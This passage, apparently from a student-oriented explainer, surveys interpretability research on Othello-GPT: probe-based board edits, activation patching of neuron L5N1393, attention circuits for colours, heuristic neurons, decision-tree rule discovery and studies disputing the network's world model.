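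In a different edit, Baldwin changed whose turn it was by adding the "black to play" direction after the first layer in a position where White was to move. The probe's reading of the board did not change immediately, but over the following layers the network recomputed the board with "mine" and "theirs" mostly swapped. A few squares were wrong, and in one example two illegal moves became as probable as the legal ones. The network evidently uses the turn to compute whose disc is on each square.

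Lee and colleagues have since changed several squares at once with near-zero errors by adding one vector for each square at every layer. They tried ten strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for each vector and tested every combination on each position, or 1,000 combinations for three squares. If they kept the best combination for each position, the result shows that suitable strengths exist, but a student wouldn't know them in advance.

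An edit can succeed with a direction that is only roughly right, so a successful edit doesn't establish that the direction is exact. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games, then edited the board of one game with directions from the other game's probe. This worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe, even for normal Othello and DelFlank, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67.

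### Patching between two games

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one important detail. The clean input produces the behaviour being studied and the corrupted input doesn't. Whatever the inputs have in common cancels out, which helps to isolate one small computation among the many in the network.

Nanda first wanted two games with similar boards but different moves at a few key points, which was difficult because changing an early move can make later ones illegal. Nanda instead took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last, from H0 to G0. C0 is a legal reply to H0 but not to G0, probably because a disc on G0 can capture along the diagonal through F1 and E2, and changing the colour of E2 could stop C0 from capturing the disc on D1.

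The logit for C0 is high in the clean run and low in the corrupted one, so it can measure the effect of copying an activation between them. For a patch into the corrupted run, the normalised score is

$$R = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where ℓ is the logit for C0. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit. If the logit were 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a patch that raised it to 2 would score 6/8, or 0.75.

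Each move's position in this network can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the streams of the first 29 moves are identical in both runs and only the last one differs. Copying that entire last stream from the clean run after any layer would score 1, because the later layers would receive exactly what they received in the clean run. A student therefore has to copy the output of one component at a time to learn anything.

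Nanda started with the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. MLP5, MLP6 and MLP0 mattered a lot, layer 7 attention and MLP4 mattered a little, and the rest did not matter. Among individual attention heads, only head 0 in layer 7 stood out, and Nanda couldn't work out much about what it did.

Neurons were more informative. Nanda first used direct logit attribution to compare how much each neuron added directly to the C0 logit in the two runs. Only about ten neurons differed much. Two of them, both in layer 7, almost cancelled out, with differences of +2.43 and −2.47. Patching all 16,384 neurons would have been too slow, so Nanda patched those whose activations had changed most between the runs. Restoring the clean activation of one layer 5 neuron, L5N1393, recovered 75% of the difference.

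Attribution patching is a faster way to screen every neuron. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch. According to TransformerLens' *Tutorials*, the approximation is good for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for a whole residual stream.

### Restoring and removing

Nanda also patched neurons in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run to test which neurons were necessary. No single neuron was, although those in layer 7 had a small effect. If each neuron contributed independently to the C0 logit, removing L5N1393 would have changed the logit as much as restoring the neuron did. Removing it had a smaller effect, so this neuron's effect depends on the rest of the network.

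*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains such mismatches with two simple circuits in which an output depends on parts A and B:

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Output needs A and B | No effect, because B is still missing | Output lost |
| Output needs A or B | Output recovered | No effect, because B is still there |

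Restoring an activation therefore tests whether it is sufficient, and removing it tests whether it is necessary (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). L5N1393 behaves like a part of the OR circuit, so a student who only removed activations would have missed it. Nanda was not surprised by this behavior, since one neuron is a small part of the network and dropout encourages backups.

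However, the 75% may overstate what L5N1393 does in normal play. It was much larger than the neuron's direct contribution to the C0 logit, so most of the effect had to pass through later layers. Nanda found that MLP7, which had made little difference to C0 in either ordinary run, contributed significantly in the patched one. In both ordinary runs, one neuron in layer 7 strongly lowered the C0 logit, and restoring L5N1393 greatly weakened this effect. Nanda guessed that layer 7 was compensating for missing activations, a behavior learned under dropout. If so, part of the recovery comes from a mixture of activations that neither game would produce.

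The experiment also covers only one pair of games and one logit. It measures how the network uses the change from H0 to G0 to decide that C0 is illegal, and other neurons would probably have mattered for a different pair of games.

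## Working out what neurons and heads do

Activation patching identified the neuron L5N1393 in one pair of games, but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to on other boards. In the last task, a student uses the probe's board directions to find out. The same directions help trace how heads and layers compute the board.

### L5N1393

A neuron computes its activation from a vector of input weights and a constant *b*:

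$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x} + b)$$

Here *x̂* is the residual stream after a rescaling step. The neuron then adds *a* times its output vector, *w*_out, to the stream. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.17.

Nanda first described L5N1393 in terms of colours. On odd moves it seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and on even moves the reverse. The two descriptions become one if D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. The full hypothesis is that the neuron detects

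$$\text{C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine}$$

This is enough to make C0 legal, since a disc there captures D1.

The quickest check is to look at the boards that activate the neuron most. Nanda ran 50 games, or about 3,000 moves, and averaged the boards with the highest activations. On those boards, D1 was always theirs and E2 was always mine. The result is encouraging, but the check leaves out boards on which the neuron is only moderately active.

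The input weights provide a second check without using any games. The student computes the cosine similarity between *w*_in and each probe direction, which shows how strongly each square's state raises or lowers the activation. The three squares in the hypothesis stand out. This method can only find features that the probe covers, so Nanda also measured how much of *w*_in lies in the span of the probe directions, and got 64%. If that is a share of squared length, a random vector would score about 24%, because the board takes up 124 of the 512 dimensions (64 for mine or theirs and 60 for empty). The neuron clearly reads the board, but over a third of its input weights remain unexplained.

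Direct logit attribution instead measures the neuron's direct effect on the output, by taking the dot product of *w*_out with the unembedding vector for each move. L5N1393 raises the logit for C0 a lot, as expected under the hypothesis, but it also raises D1 a little, which makes no sense if D1 holds an enemy disc whenever the neuron is active. The boost may be harmless, since later layers could cancel it. Direct attribution also misses effects that pass through later layers, which made up most of the neuron's effect on C0 in the patching experiment.

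A spectrum plot is the most demanding of the four checks because it uses the neuron's whole range of activations. The student records the activation at every move of many games, then draws one histogram for moves where the board contains the proposed pattern and another for the rest. If the neuron detects exactly this pattern, the two histograms should barely overlap. The method suits Othello well because a few lines of code can check a board for the pattern, whereas features of ordinary text seldom have an exact test.

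In Nanda's plot, nearly all the high activations came from boards with the pattern, but many boards with the pattern gave negative activations. GELU's minimum is −0.17, so a negative activation means the neuron is effectively off. The pattern is therefore close to necessary for a strong activation but not sufficient. Nanda thought the neuron might still detect a single, more specific feature. To look for it, a student could compare the boards with the pattern that gave the highest and lowest activations, refine the hypothesis, and test it by replacing the neuron's activation with its average.

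### Splitting the board into contributions

The residual stream is a sum, and a probe direction *d* reads it with a dot product, so the reading is a sum too. For the stream after layer 6, where Nanda trained the probe,

$$d \cdot x^{7} = d \cdot x^{0} + \sum_{l=0}^{6}\Big(\sum_h d \cdot \mathrm{Att}^h_l + d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_l\Big)$$

Each term is the amount one component adds to a reading such as "F5 is mine". This is direct logit attribution with a board direction in place of a move's unembedding vector. Students can split the MLP terms further into contributions from single neurons. In one game Nanda examined, the MLP layers added almost nothing to the mine/theirs reading of most squares, but added a lot for a stripe of discs the opponent had just captured. Nanda guessed that MLPs compute captures and attention heads combine the results.

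The circuit for empty squares is simpler, because the network only has to pass along which moves have been played. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the weights that a first-layer head uses to copy information, then compared the result with the "empty" direction for that square. The average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, so the heads write almost the opposite of "empty". The first attention layer raises the accuracy of a probe for empty squares from 76.8% to 98.9%.

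The working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* reports similar findings from a single game. The embedding marks the square of the latest move, and some first-layer heads carry this information to later positions. One head mainly carries the previous move, and another carries the move before that.

### Copying colours from earlier moves

It is harder to compute whose disc is on a square. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to one player's moves, which they can do by attending to every second position. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that most of the network's heads are of this kind. Their attention barely depends on the particular game and is usually weaker for more distant positions.

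Separate heads for the two players make sense because "mine" and "theirs" swap after every move. A head can copy a disc's label unchanged from an earlier position where the same player was about to move, but it has to reverse the label if the other player was about to move. Maar proposed that heads do this and called the mechanism the previous color circuit. It gives more weight to recent positions and to positions where the disc had just flipped, so the result is roughly the colour the disc took when it last flipped.

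The network has a direction for such flips, and Nanda and colleagues also used that direction to edit the network's predictions. Their linear probe for flips has an F1 score of 97 out of 100, which means it finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

In one of Maar's examples, the residual stream at position 19 first represents D3 as "theirs". The layer 1 attention heads change this to "mine" because D3 flipped at position 16. An MLP neuron in the same layer, L1N1411, then changes it back because the latest move captured the disc.

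To test the circuit on 64,000 games, Maar removed everything from the attention layers' input except the stream's average and the directions for mine, theirs and flipped. The probe then gave the same label for the heads' new output as for their original output on 81.8% of filled squares. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. Keeping only the flipped direction gave 76.8%. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square, but Maar considers the circuit only a rough approximation.

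### A bag of heuristics

To work out which discs the latest move flips, the network needs the board from one move earlier. But it processes all positions in parallel, so the previous position's board is finished only at the layer where the current position's board should be finished too. Earlier layers can only use partly computed boards.

In 2024 a team on Nanda's training programme proposed that the network does this with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. Their main example is the neuron L1N421. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is correct if the move captured B4 and C4 between A4 and D4, since all four discs then belong to the player who has just moved. But the neuron fires regardless of the discs' colours, even when there is no capture,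 so later layers have to correct the mistake. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

The team found a similar division of labour in how the network turns the board into legal moves. In total, 1,036 patterns make a move legal. A corner, for example, has 18, because a capture from there can run in three directions and take one to six discs. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each serve a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. L5N1393 seems to be a less exact neuron of this kind.

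Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of their move by an average of 1.5%. Switching them off in layer 7 raised it by 15%, so the layer 7 neurons lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities. This is consistent with both of Nanda's ordinary runs, in which a layer 7 neuron lowered the C0 logit. The team could not rule out that the network also learned a compact general algorithm.

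Maar tested part of this account and got a negative result. Each of Maar's rules specified a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end of the line. Maar matched neurons to rules by their average activations over 10,000 games. At each move, Maar then kept the activations of the neurons in a layer whose rule applied and replaced the rest with their averages. If the matched neurons do the flipping, the layer should still flip the right discs. Layers did no better than when all their neurons were replaced, except for later layers, where many neurons matched a rule and so stayed active.

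Maar calls this mild evidence against the heuristics account, but checked only one example thoroughly and warns of a possible bug. The evidence mostly counts against one kind of rule. L1N421 depends on which squares are filled, not on an exact count of enemy discs, so Maar's list of rules would describe this neuron poorly.

### Finding the rules automatically

Singh and colleagues used decision trees instead of searching by hand. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict the activation from 320 yes/no facts about the game: the state of each square, the latest move, and which discs it flipped. Each path through a tree is an AND of conditions, and the neuron's rule is the OR of the paths that end in high activations. Students can use the researchers' tool to enter a pattern such as "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" and get the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

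Decision trees of depth four, trained on 6,000 games, explained over 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Depth four is enough for L5N1393's three conditions, but a path of four yes/no questions can't check every square of a long capture. Some of the neurons below the 0.7 threshold may therefore follow rules that the trees were too shallow to express.

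They then tested whether the neurons affect the moves as their trees predict. For each square, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons for one of them. This should hurt the move when it depends on that pattern and leave it mostly intact when it depends on the other. For the 48 squares outside the central sixteen, the shares of positions in which the move lost most of its probability were:

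| Probability falls below | Pattern of the switched-off neurons | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons are specific to their patterns. But without them, the move still kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions, so the network must have other ways to predict it.

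A single neuron may also mix several features. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to separate them in a six-layer network for six-by-six Othello by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider layer trained so that only a few of its units are active at once. Zhang then used decision trees to predict when each unit was active. The trees achieved an F1 score above 0.99 for 58.1% of the units in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. Many of those first-layer units simply recorded whether someone had played on a given square.

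This decline seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues, who found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 of eight. Part of the difference comes from the strict cutoff. With the cutoff at an F1 score of 0.90, 71% of the units in Zhang's last layer pass, though often with trees too deep for a person to follow. Zhang also argues that separating the features overcomes a ceiling in the earlier results, but the F1 and R² scores aren't comparable, because F1 here measures only whether a unit is on or off, while R² also depends on how active it is.

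### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the unembedding ranked exactly the legal moves at the top. From about move 30 on, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

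Requiring all 64 squares to be read correctly is a strict test, but the pattern remained when the requirement was only 90% of the board, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by enemy discs" may often be enough. The network still uses its board representation, since editing it changes the predicted moves even after move 30. It may run both methods in parallel, or make a rough prediction in early layers and refine it in later ones.

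### Does the network have a world model?

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT's board as a world model, an internal representation of the system that produced the training data. Two 2025 studies tested this without board probes and reached opposite conclusions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games. With the full synthetic data, each chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers then linearly mapped one model's activations to another's and found cosine similarities of 73% to 97% on synthetic games. They conclude that the models learn similar features of the board, and regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

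The similarity between the models is weak evidence that they represent the board accurately. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. An accurate board representation can't explain the similarity between models with such high error rates. They may simply encode the list of moves in similar ways. Even the fully trained models had error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row, far above the roughly 0.2% expected if each move had an independent 0.1% chance of error. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal board remain much better evidence, because they show that the representation affects the model's moves.

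Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a trained network uses the board when it learns something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, their 12-layer transformer scored 0.703 for consistency on the same board and 0.624 for distinguishing different boards. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843.

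So training on Othello didn't help at all. The network was also more likely to give the same answer for two different boards if they had the same legal moves, so Vafa and colleagues suggest that it sorts games by their legal moves rather than by their boards. They cite the bag of heuristics in support. But some of those heuristics update the network's representation of the board, so they partly explain how it computes a board, rather than what it does instead of computing one.

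Their own results also count against their argument. When they fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained one also did better on two other questions about the board, so training had taught it something useful about where the discs are. The random labels are a strange test for a network that represents each square separately, because such a network will treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar. This lowers its second score even if it represents both boards perfectly. The test also covered only 210 openings of ten moves, all reorderings of the same moves.

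The first score is harder to dismiss, because a network that relied only on the board would always give the same answer for the same board. The residual stream also carries the latest move and traces of the order of play, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can lead the network to use those instead. A network can therefore represent the board accurately and use it to choose legal moves without relying on it for every new task.
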